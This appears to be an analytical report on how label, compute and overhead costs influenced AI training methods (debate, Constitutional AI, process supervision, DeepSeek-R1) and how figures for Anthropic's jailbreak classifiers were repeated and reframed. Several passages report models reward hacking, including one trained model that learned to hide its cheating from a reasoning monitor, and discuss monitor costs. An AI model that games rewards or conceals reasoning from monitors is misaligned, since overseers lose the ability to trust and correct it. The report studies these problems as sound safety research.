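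Anthropic's version of debate also required more work from the judge, who had to consider the entire argument instead of one disputed point. The company's researchers expected this to make the method less brittle but to make some questions "extremely expensive to resolve", and they accepted that trade-off in their plan.

In Radhakrishnan's experiment, versions of Claude 2 argued about stories the judge had not read. Training the debaters and the judge together raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. He thought the biggest bottleneck was a shortage of tasks and data. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, the models had often failed even to respond to their opponents' arguments or stay coherent over several rounds.

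Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have worked on reducing debate's cost. Two of them, including Irving, co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time*, which calls human time "typically one of the most expensive resources". The paper gives this as a reason to study the judge's workload and presents its result as support for using debate.

None of these documents gives cost as a reason for leaving debate out of a released model's training. They give no other reason either, so cost may have mattered in discussions the companies haven't published.

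### Other explanations

The limits of the models explain well why debate was passed over in the early years. In 2018 they couldn't debate in ordinary language, and in 2023 Anthropic still designed its experiment so that the debaters never had to answer each other. After that, the evidence was too mixed to make a strong case for adopting debate. Kenton and colleagues believe they were the first to show that fully training a highly capable model through debate reduces reward hacking and improves peak accuracy, and they did so only in August 2026.

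Developers also had easier options. On math and programming tasks, they can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. On other tasks, they can use human labels or a single model's judgement. Debate would be most valuable where nobody can check the answers reliably, but showing that it works is also hardest there. Kenton and colleagues consider this the most important open question about their results.

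Cost still matters alongside these explanations. A company might pay for several times as many training steps to gain 20 percentage points of accuracy, but not to gain two. If debate's benefits were larger or better established, the same cost might seem reasonable.

At least one group has already accepted some of the extra computing that debate requires. Li and colleagues note that Shao and colleagues used a similar method in 2025 for large-scale training in mathematical reasoning. Each proof needed more computing because one model criticized it and another criticized the critique.

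## Did the price of human labels decide how models are trained?

The price of human labels influenced how developers train models, but it was rarely their main stated reason. Anthropic gave four reasons for replacing some of its human labels with AI labels in 2022, and none was the price of a label. DeepSeek mentioned both labelling and computing when it chose in 2025 to grade only the final answers to reasoning problems, but it also worried that the model would learn to fool a more detailed grader. Both developers needed a very large number of judgements and a quick way to get new ones.

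### How a model takes over the comparisons

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept the usual procedure for training from human feedback but had a model make some of the comparisons between answers, using 16 principles they wrote in plain language. Under one principle, the model chooses the less harmful of two answers, preferring what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.

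In the first of two training stages, a model trained only to be helpful responds to a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful answer. The model then criticizes its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. For example, a model that has just recommended an app for getting into a neighbor's wifi points out that this invades the neighbor's privacy, then rewrites its answer to advise against it. The researchers repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each prompt and trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

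In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model judged which was less harmful. The researchers used the feedback model's probabilities as labels. If it gave one answer a 70% chance of being less harmful, the label was 0.7, which worked much better than rounding it to 1. They combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a preference model on both, and used it to train the final model.

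### Anthropic's four reasons

Bai and colleagues had four aims: to find out whether AI could help people supervise other AI, to stop their model from giving evasive answers, to make the rules behind its behavior easier to see, and to avoid collecting new human labels every time they changed the objective. In discussing the first aim, they wrote that AI supervision "may be more efficient than collecting human feedback". This is a belief about efficiency, which includes price but is broader.

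Their problem with evasive answers shows why they wanted to be able to change labels quickly. In earlier work, they asked workers to choose the more harmless of two answers, and the workers often rewarded the model for refusing to discuss a subject. The researchers later decided that the model should explain its objections instead. They changed the instructions for the workers who tested the finished models, but the existing training labels still favored evasion. The researchers would have had to collect those labels again to correct them by hand.

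With AI labels, the researchers could edit the principles and run the feedback model again. They did this when some models became too harsh or started telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most replies to provocative prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Anthropic kept the human labels for helpfulness, although the researchers expected that AI could replace those too. If the company had mainly wanted to spend less on labelling, it would have had a reason to replace both kinds. This is only weak evidence that saving money wasn't the main aim, because Anthropic already had a large collection of helpfulness labels.

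Later writers have emphasized price more. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), presents AI feedback as a solution to the cost of human annotation and gives Constitutional AI as an influential example. The method does reduce that cost, but its inventors did not include this among the four reasons they listed.

### Rebuilding the $0.67 and the $0.06

A widely used comparison of prices comes from Google. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated what it costs to decide which of two summaries of a Reddit post is better. (RLHF and RLAIF stand for reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback.) Their calculation was:

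AI label = 2 × (830 input tokens × $0.03/1,000 + 61 output tokens × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057

human label = 304 words × $0.11/50 words = $0.67

The AI cost is doubled because the model judges each pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. A language model's choice can depend on which summary comes first, and averaging the two judgements reduces this bias.

Both figures are estimates, not amounts anyone paid for the labels in the study. The AI labels came from Google's PaLM 2, but the researchers used the list price of OpenAI's GPT-4. The human labels came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published, and the researchers priced them at Google Cloud's rate for sorting short texts into categories. That rate depends on the number of words, so an easy comparison costs as much as a hard one of the same length.

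The AI estimate also seems to include the price of only one of the model's two readings of the prompt. In the method the paper describes, the model reads the prompt and writes its reasoning, then reads the prompt again with that reasoning attached and gives a verdict. Unless the system reuses its earlier computation, charging for both readings raises the price to about $0.11 per label. A human label would then cost about 6 times as much as an AI label, instead of nearly 12 times.

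The gap has since widened. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives 2026 prices of $1 or more for a human preference label, sometimes over $10, and less than a cent for an AI label. At those prices, a human label costs at least 100 times as much as an AI label.

### Are the AI labels as good?

Lee and colleagues trained models on each kind of label and asked people to judge the results. For the first two tasks, the table shows how often people preferred the trained model to the model it started from. For the third, it shows how often they judged an answer harmless.

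| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tasks are not statistically significant. The trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and people may simply prefer longer summaries. After a correction for length, the two figures for summaries fell to 61% and 59%, still close to each other.

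AI labels did worse than human labels when used to train reward models (the models that learn to predict the labels). For summaries, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with new human judgements 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. This test favors the human labels because the new judgements came from the same dataset as they did. Lee and colleagues also think that a reward model's accuracy may be a poor guide to how useful it is in training.

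Human and AI labels tend to have different kinds of errors. Lambert's textbook describes human data as having high noise and low bias. People disagree a lot, but many of their mistakes cancel out. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Asking one model three times helps much less if it makes the same mistake each time.

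Lee and colleagues tried something similar, having the model write 16 different explanations for each judgement and averaging the resulting verdicts. This took many times more computation, but agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the explanations.

A model in training can also learn to exploit the systematic errors of an AI judge, as Google DeepMind found in its 2026 experiments on debate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a related problem with a reward model for helpfulness, which DeepSeek trained on 66,000 comparisons made by another of its models. DeepSeek collected four judgements of each pair, randomized the order of the answers, kept only clear preferences and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. It still used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training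 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Combining human and AI labels

One compromise is to buy many AI labels and a few human ones. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds and found no improvement over human labels alone. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model used only human labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggested other ways to combine the two kinds of label, such as training on AI feedback first and then collecting human judgements of the improved model.

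More recent work treats AI labels as plentiful but biased measurements of human preferences. The 2026 statistical review describes research from the same year that combines these labels with a small amount of high-quality human data and proves that this recovers human preferences under certain conditions.

A small human sample can help correct an AI judge's bias. In a simplified example, an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 60% of 100,000 pairs. People check 1,000 of those pairs and prefer the longer answer in only 52%, while the AI again prefers it in 60%. The developer can then estimate the AI's bias toward length at about 8 percentage points and correct for it without paying people to check the other 99,000 pairs. The developer could still miss biases that nobody thought to check for.

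In a textbook, Lambert recommends trying AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human data eventually. Lambert says researchers have not fully established where human feedback works better and where AI feedback does. Some early studies, especially those that tested only chat, found that AI labels could replace human ones completely.

### A budget for Anthropic's comparisons

A price per label leaves out the work of writing the rules, checking the results and correcting errors that all the labels share. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the costs of setting up AI labelling and of training human annotators.

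Writing the rules can take a lot of trial and error. For summaries, a more detailed prompt that also asked for reasoning raised the AI's agreement with people only from 76.1% to 78.0%. But people preferred summaries from the model trained on those labels 59% of the time over summaries from the model trained on the simpler prompt's labels. A small difference in the instructions can therefore affect the trained model, and a developer may have to train and test several models to detect the effect.

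People also have to test the trained models. Bai and colleagues collected 18,409 human comparisons to evaluate 24 versions of their models, or about one comparison for every ten AI labels they used in training.

The following budget applies the published prices to Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. It assumes writing and revising the instructions takes four weeks of staff time at a hypothetical $5,000 a week, whether humans or an AI do the labelling. The 2026 columns use $1 for a human label and one cent for an AI label.

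| Cost | Human, 2023 prices | AI, 2023 prices | Human, 2026 prices | AI, 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | $122,500 | $11,000 | $182,800 | $1,800 |
| Instructions | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Human tests | $12,300 | $12,300 | $18,400 | $18,400 |
| **Total** | **$154,800** | **$43,300** | **$221,200** | **$40,200** |

At 2023 prices, a human label costs about 11 times as much as an AI label, but a project that uses human labels costs only 3.6 times as much as one that uses AI labels. At 2026 prices, a human label costs 100 times as much, and the whole project costs 5.5 times as much. AI labels now make up less than 5% of the budget of a project that uses them, so making them even cheaper would save very little.

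Labels from a model have a greater advantage when the rules change and a new set is needed. The new set would cost another $122,500 from people or $11,000 from a model at 2023 prices. People would also take much longer than a model. At two minutes per comparison, 50 people working 40 hours a week would need about three weeks.

Saving about $100,000 is welcome to a company training a large language model, but too little to determine how it trains the model. Price probably matters more to academic groups. The budget supports Anthropic's stated reason, that AI labels made it quicker to change the objective, and the quality results explain why it could switch without making the model worse. Bai and colleagues also recognized a risk not shown in the table, that needing less human feedback makes it easier for developers to release a system that people have not observed closely.

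### Checking the steps or only the answer

A developer who trains a model to solve math problems can grade each step of a solution (process supervision) or only the final answer (outcome supervision). Final answers are much easier to grade if the problems come with an answer key.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. One model learned from its own solutions that reached the right final answer. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The researchers also trained reward models, some on final answers and others on human labels for each step, and used them to choose the best of 96 attempts. The last column in the table shows how often solutions with the right answer contained a reasoning mistake.

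| Training | How the researchers chose an attempt | Wrong final answer | Right answer, faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

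The two kinds of training gave similar numbers of correct answers. Training on final answers needed only one to four tokens of human-provided text per question, compared with hundreds for a full solution, but it led to more faulty reasoning. For example, one model correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

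A reward model trained only on final answers reduced these errors without any step labels. Using it to choose among attempts cut faulty reasoning by more than a third for the model trained on final answers and by about 60% for the model trained on human solutions. The reward model's scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels it had trained on 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a good step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not happen in other subjects, where bad reasoning can sometimes help a model get a high score.

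Labelling costs also limited the study by Uesato and colleagues, who used only one dataset because recruiting people who could judge the reasoning "imposes a large up-front cost". After discarding about 20% of their data, they had 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions.

### What 800,000 step labels bought

OpenAI tried process supervision on a much larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on about 800,000 step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style math problems. The team collected 1,085,590 labels, but about a quarter were quality checks or came from tasks the labellers couldn't complete. Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before they could do most of the work.

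The researchers had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to pick one. The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two reward models' training sets were not comparable, so the researchers repeated the experiment with smaller models, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results at every amount of data they tried.

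This result doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepMind study. Lightman and colleagues point out that, in their data, a small number of step labels and a large number of final-answer labels give similar performance. Step labels may therefore be worth buying only in large numbers.

In a talk about the work, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that final-answer grading was probably popular because it was so easy. He also said the team could attempt the full process with GPT-4 only once because a million labels were very expensive. Many of the labellers were doctoral students in math and physics, who earned a little more than they would have as teaching assistants. His account is direct evidence that cost limited how many experiments OpenAI could run, but OpenAI still ran the large one.

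### Was the alignment tax negative?

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI said it hoped this would lead more developers to use process supervision.

The claimed safety benefit of step labels is that they reward reasoning people approve of, while final-answer grading rewards any reasoning that reaches the right answer. Uesato and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rated each action by itself, the assistant would gain nothing from changing what users want in the future.

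However, the tax is negative only in Leike's first sense, performance. Collecting 800,000 labels is, in his terms, a large development tax. The tests also measured only how well the reward models chose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the study doesn't show whether such training would make a model's reasoning more honest.

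Later evidence makes this benefit less certain. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model penalized for suspicious reasoning learned to hide its cheating. Rewarding correct steps may carry the same risk. Bowen Baker also co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

### Step labels without people

Researchers soon found ways to avoid human step labels. *MM-PRM* (2025), a study of math problems with images, describes a common method called Monte Carlo estimation. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If seven of eight attempts succeed from one step but only one succeeds from the next, the second step probably contains a mistake.

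These labels measure something slightly different from human ones. A correct step can get a low score if the problem is too hard for the model to finish, and a wrong step can get a high score if the model usually corrects itself. More importantly, the method rewards whatever tends to lead to the right answer, so it loses some of the safety benefit of having people approve the reasoning. It also needs an answer key, and a developer who has one can grade the final answers instead.

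Other methods reduce the labelling further. *BioPRM* (2026), which applies step checking to biology protocols, notes that researchers can derive step rewards from final-answer labels alone if they define the reward in a particular way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work that trains step graders with formal verification tools, which check logic mechanically. Its own method replaces the learned grader with programmed checks and needs no step labels.

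Cheaper labels have not solved the problem of quality. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing step-level reward models usually fail on math problems harder than those in the standard datasets they trained on, and do worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step. *VeriGate* (2026) says step-level reward models help a model learn which steps mattered, but warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their flaws. Most of the research still concerns formal reasoning, according to *PRO-Step* (2026), though *BioPRM* cites extensions to science and medicine.

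### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 reasoning model, with two simple rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for using the required format. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

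If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and a correct one earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely, without anyone grading their steps. The model's accuracy on a math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models to grade either steps or final answers in these tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company had observed that such models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes "substantial computational resources" and complicates the whole process.

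The report also lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale well. Third, a model will inevitably learn to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more resources. DeepSeek said its failures did not prove that the approach couldn't work.

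Labour was also part of the original motivation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes a statement in the first version of DeepSeek's report that the company's earlier work depended heavily on labelled data that was "time-intensive to gather". The revised version adds another reason for avoiding human examples of reasoning, the hypothesis that they might prevent the model from finding better methods of its own.

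DeepSeek gave no figure for the computation involved, but running a step-level grader might not add very much. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so a grader of the same size that reads each solution once would add about 25%. Repeated retraining and any new labels would add to the expense. But without reward hacking, DeepSeek would have had less need to retrain the grader, so this quality problem was probably the source of much of the expense.

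*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also explains DeepSeek's choice, citing reward hacking, the availability of checkable answers, the comparison within each group, and the model's ability to learn to correct itself. It doesn't mention computing or labelling costs.

### A budget for step labels

OpenAI did not publish what it paid for its step labels. If a doctoral student earned $30 an hour and took five minutes to label each solution, labeling OpenAI's 101,599 solutions would take about 8,500 hours and cost about $254,000, or 32 cents for each of the 800,000 usable labels.

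OpenAI reduced the number of labels it needed by having people label wrong solutions that its current reward model rated highly. In a simulation with smaller models, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Without it, the same benefit might have cost about $660,000.

Automatic labels would be much cheaper. Finishing each of 800,000 partial solutions eight times, at 300 tokens per attempt, takes 1.92 billion tokens. These would cost about $115,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price of $60 per million output tokens, but only about $7,700 at the December 2024 price of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both figures leave out the cost of reading the problems. DeepSeek could have used automatic labels in 2025 but thought they might not be good enough, so the price of human labels can't explain why it avoided step-level grading.

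Scale is a better explanation. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 training steps with 512 solutions in each, or about 5.3 million in total. Having people label every reasoning step in those solutions would cost about $13 million at the same rate, and probably much more because the solutions were long. Nobody would do this by hand, so step-level rewards at this scale require a learned grader, which the model may learn to fool. A program that checks the final answer costs almost nothing to run and is much harder to fool.

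The time saved by grading only the outcome depends on having an answer key. Lightman and colleagues asked people to mark a solution only up to its first mistake. They pointed out that without a key, someone judging the whole solution has to look for that mistake anyway. A legal argument or a research plan has no answer key, so grading only the outcome could take people about as long as grading the steps.

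## How do cost beliefs spread, and why do they go unchecked?

In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues wrote that their improved constitutional classifiers "maintain deployment viability" with an overhead of 23.7%. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues cited the same overhead, given as 23%, as one of two things that had "limited the deployment viability" of that system. Nobody published a new measurement in between. About half of the later paper's 29 authors had also worked on the earlier one.

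Both judgements could be honest, because neither group defined viability. Sharma and colleagues asked for "reasonable inference overhead" and set no limit. Their system looked cheap beside the prototype they compared it with, which refused 44% of traffic and would have had an overhead of about 89% by the same list-price method. A year later, it looked expensive because Cunningham and colleagues were comparing it with a cascade that needed about one twenty-ninth of the computing. Anthropic had also run classifiers for months by then and may have learned how much overhead it could afford, but their paper doesn't mention this.

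### An increase that became a rate

The other supposed limit on viability was "a refusal rate of 0.38%". Sharma and colleagues had instead reported an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals. Claude refuses some requests without any classifier, and if a classifier blocks one of these, the block adds to the classifier's refusal rate but not to the increase. The old classifiers may therefore have blocked more than 0.38% of conversations.

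In its January 2026 announcement, Anthropic compared the 0.38% with the new system's 0.05% and reported an 87% drop. The arithmetic is right, but the paper behind the announcement contains a closer comparison. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of queries. The new system's rate is about 32% lower than that. Two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

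| System | Topics covered | Traffic | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers, broad version | All CBRN weapons | Claude.ai | 1.74% |
| 2025 classifiers, narrow version | Chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38-point increase |
| 2026 version of the old design | All CBRN weapons | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | All CBRN weapons | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
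| Cascade of two classifiers | All CBRN weapons | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Cascade led by a probe | All CBRN weapons | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but 93% of that fall lies between the 2025 figure and the figure for the 2026 version of the same basic design, so the exchange classifier, the cascade and the probe can't account for it. Replacing the cascade of two classifiers with one led by a probe raised refusals by 39%. Anthropic may well have thought this acceptable in exchange for an eightfold saving in computing, but a reader of the announcement would not know about the trade-off.

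Much of the fall in refusals probably came from a change of settings. In 2025 the researchers let the classifiers add up to half a percentage point of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the 2026 comparison they set the old design to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The limit became about five times as strict, and refusals on real traffic also fell about fivefold, from 0.38% to 0.073%. The close match is partly coincidence, since the two limits apply to different selections of conversations. A classifier that refuses less will normally miss more attacks, unless better training makes up for it.

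The units may have changed too. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. If a typical conversation had seven or eight queries and the classifiers blocked only one query in each blocked conversation, 0.38% of conversations would equal about 0.05% of queries. The difference in units matters less if Sharma and colleagues checked each conversation only once, but they don't specify whether they did.

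Differences in subject, by contrast, make the drop look smaller. The 0.38% came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 systems covered all four kinds. The 2025 version with that broader coverage refused 1.74% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is 97%. The same final system therefore cut refusals by 32%, 87% or 97%, depending on the starting point. The 32% is the best guide to what the new design achieved, because one team produced both of the refusal rates it compares, with similar settings and subjects. Even so, the two systems guarded different models, and the researchers generally used data from the first week after each deployment but from a whole month for the final system.

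The 0.38% figure was also imprecise, since the roughly 19 extra refusals behind it would be compatible with a true increase anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. The increase was probably real, because adding a classifier can cause refusals but can hardly prevent them. But in February 2025 Anthropic called it "not statistically significant", meaning that its test could not rule out an increase of zero, and a percentage drop from a number that might be zero has little meaning. Anthropic dropped this qualification when it used the figure as a baseline for the new system.

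The announcement omits another qualification from the 2026 paper. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which the system blocked nobody. The announcement calls this "one month of deployment" and describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. In the paper, the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system would have refused, and a few of those may have been harmful.

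### What each retelling leaves out

Publications outside Anthropic repeated the figures with even fewer of their original conditions. United Nations University's *From 'Catching Bad Words' to 'Understanding Bad Intent'* explains the 2026 paper to organizations that run chatbots. It lists the old classifiers' 23% overhead under the heading "Too Expensive". The table traces the overhead figure from its origin to that page.

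| Source | Overhead | Models named with it | Described as an estimate | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2025 | 23.7% | Both | Yes | Moderate |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 23.7% | Guarded model only | No | Moderate, or "minimal" |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | About 25% | Both | No | A reason to look for savings |
| Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 | 23% | Neither | No | A limit on viability |
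| Anthropic, January 2026 | 23.7% | Neither | No | A drawback |
| United Nations University | 23% | Neither | No | "Too Expensive" |

The changes to the number are harmless, but without the models' names, a reader can't work out how the overhead would change for a more expensive guarded model.

United Nations University reports the 0.38% as a false positive rate, saying that "roughly 1 in 260 legitimate queries" were blocked. It leaves out that the figure was an increase, and that it came from a chemical-weapons classifier and a sample of 5,000 conversations. The university also describes the 40-fold saving as relative to "previous Constitutional Classifiers", but that saving is relative to the exchange classifier. The saving over the older design is about 29-fold.

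According to the page, a 40-fold reduction "translates directly to lower cloud computing bills" for businesses. If a company pays $100,000 to run a model and $23,700 for classifiers, cutting the classifiers' cost by a factor of 40 would lower the total bill by 19%, from $123,700 to about $100,600. The page also includes the caveat that most businesses use models through another company's service and can't install probes. For them, the comparable saving is the two-classifier cascade's 3.6-fold reduction relative to the older design, part of which came from newer models and better engineering.

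Some retellings avoid these mistakes. Paper Notes, a site that summarizes research papers, calls the old classifiers "robust but expensive" but correctly gives the new system's cost as one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, which retells the 2025 announcement, includes the sample size, the lack of statistical significance, and Anthropic's view that the overhead is moderate. People who summarize a paper seem to copy its adjectives along with its numbers, so a reader's opinion of the same 23.7% overhead may depend on which year's announcement the summary came from.

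Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Sharma and colleagues as evidence that language models can be effective monitors, then warn that monitoring every interaction this way could double the cost "if using a comparably capable model". They didn't measure this, but the condition makes the claim reasonable. That condition fits Anthropic's prototype, in which Sonnet monitored Sonnet, much better than the improved system, in which the smaller Haiku monitored Sonnet.

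Someone who remembers only that "monitoring doubles the cost" also forgets that the figure depends on what the monitor reads and writes. The DeepMind study covers only monitors that check prompts. In Anthropic's sample of traffic, reading the prompts made up 86% of the guarded model's list-price cost, so a monitor with the same token prices that only read them would add 86%. For an exchange of 500 tokens in each direction, it would add only 17%, because most of the cost comes from writing the answer. A monitor that writes out its reasoning could cost far more. Kramár and colleagues counted that reasoning as free when they estimated the cost of using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and pointed out that this made Pro look cheaper than it was.

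### Citation as a source of authority

Medical research offers a better-documented case of claims changing as people repeat them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg traced a belief about the role of the protein beta amyloid in a muscle disease through 242 papers and 675 citations. Four papers that supported the belief received 94% of the citations to original data, while six papers with data that weakened or contradicted it received the other 6%. Review articles with no new data spread the belief further, and some papers cited a hypothesis as established fact.

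Two of Greenberg's patterns appear here on a small scale. Sharma and colleagues estimated what their classifiers would cost at list prices. A year later, Anthropic wrote that those classifiers "increased compute costs by 23.7%", as if it had observed the increase, although the estimate was for a different system from the one Anthropic deployed. The announcement also used the 0.38% figure and left out the less flattering 0.073% from the company's own table, which resembles ignoring contrary data.

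The comparison is limited because Greenberg studied a large literature with conflicting experiments, while the overhead figure passed through half a dozen documents and no published measurement contradicts it. Sharma and colleagues' calculation was also sound for the models and prices they used. Greenberg's study shows how a claim can gain authority without gaining evidence, but not how often this happens in AI safety or whether the repeated figure is wrong.

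### Is commercial secrecy to blame?

Outsiders can't check an overhead without knowing what both models cost to run, and companies rarely disclose this. In their 2025 study of reused activations, Cunningham and colleagues could not report true costs "for commercial reasons" and gave illustrative values instead. In their example, the overhead is 3% for a probe with a short added question and 4.25% for one retrained layer, which needs a similar question. The difference of 1.25 percentage points is one layer's share of the cost of running an 80-layer model. Readers can reconstruct the example this way, but they still don't know whether any version of Claude has 80 layers.

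Secrecy also affects the 2026 comparison. Cunningham and colleagues must have had some measure of the old design's cost, but they published only relative figures. The comparison was the most obvious opportunity to update the 23.7% figure.

But companies can publish an overhead without revealing a model's design, as OpenAI did when it put the cost of its internal monitoring at roughly 20%. Amodei also published a figure, close to 5% of total inference costs, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on January 26. He didn't explain the calculation, so the figure is no easier to check than the old one. It also has a different denominator. If the total includes the classifiers themselves, an overhead of 23.7% is 19% of total costs.

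Secrecy can't explain the comparison of refusal rates, because refusal rates reveal nothing about a model's architecture and Anthropic had already published the better baseline.

### Did the researchers want a costly predecessor?

Researchers who present a new safeguard want to show that it is practical, and those who improve on it want to show that it needed improving. The descriptions of the 23.7% changed in this way. Cunningham and colleagues' main comparisons also use the baseline that makes the improvement look larger in both cases, giving a 40-fold saving instead of 29-fold and the 0.38% instead of the 0.073%. The version published at ICLR keeps the 40-fold figure in its abstract, so peer review didn't change that choice. Reviewers could hardly have rerun the old system, but they could have asked for the other baseline, which was in the same table.

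There is evidence that the researchers weren't deliberately trying to make the old system look bad. They printed all four refusal rates, including the two that were lower than their final system's. They could have reported a larger drop than 87% by measuring from the 1.74% of the older system with the same broad coverage. It is also normal to cite a predecessor's best-known result, and the 0.38% was in the abstract of the predecessor's paper.

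Amodei mentioned cost for a different reason. He worries that companies could save money by dropping their classifiers, which nothing requires them to keep, and he argues that government action may ultimately be necessary. A high cost would strengthen that argument and make Anthropic's choice to keep its classifiers look more admirable. Yet he cited 5% instead of the much better-known 23.7%. Self-interest probably affects which comparison people emphasize, but it doesn't predict every figure they choose.

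### When arithmetic stands in for a bill

The 23.7% comes from prices, while many later figures come from counting operations. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, a figure that depends on what Anthropic charges. They also compared their methods with a classifier whose overhead was about 25% in operations, which depends on the size of the models. The two figures match by coincidence, and a reader could easily take them for the same measurement.

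*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) measures speed and memory use, which an operation count leaves out. It compares probes on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against separate guard models that check each prompt before the Llama model starts. Simple probes added very little delay. A more elaborate attention probe was slower, but the system still ran more than twice as fast with it as with the smallest guard model, which had 780 million parameters, and its peak memory use was 1 gigabyte lower.

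Peak memory depended mainly on whether the server had to load a second model. A cascade must keep its larger classifier loaded even if that classifier checks only 5.5% of traffic. A company with enough traffic can keep a few shared copies of the classifier in steady use, but a small company might pay for a processor that sits idle most of the day, so its bill would fall much less than its operation count. The delay comparison is less general, because a guard model can also run at the same time as the model it protects.

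Operation counts therefore help explain why people call probes free, but not why the verdict on the 23.7% figure changed, because that figure was never an operation count.

### Figures that outlive their models

Age better explains the 23.7% figure, which is for Claude 3.5 Haiku guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet at December 2024 prices. By the time Anthropic used it as a baseline for the new system, that system was running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Remeasuring the old combination would have taken work, and nobody planned to use that combination. The figure remained in use because it was the only one available and each new paper on cheaper classifiers needed a baseline.

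A figure is also harder to correct when it is repeated without the conditions it depends on. Readers can correct Cunningham and colleagues' count of 377,000 operations per token for a probe, because the paper names the model that the probe guards. United Nations University repeats the count without naming a model, so its readers don't know which model to look up. The error in this count is harmless, but an equally large error in an overhead of 20% could change a developer's decision.

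### What happens to cost forecasts elsewhere

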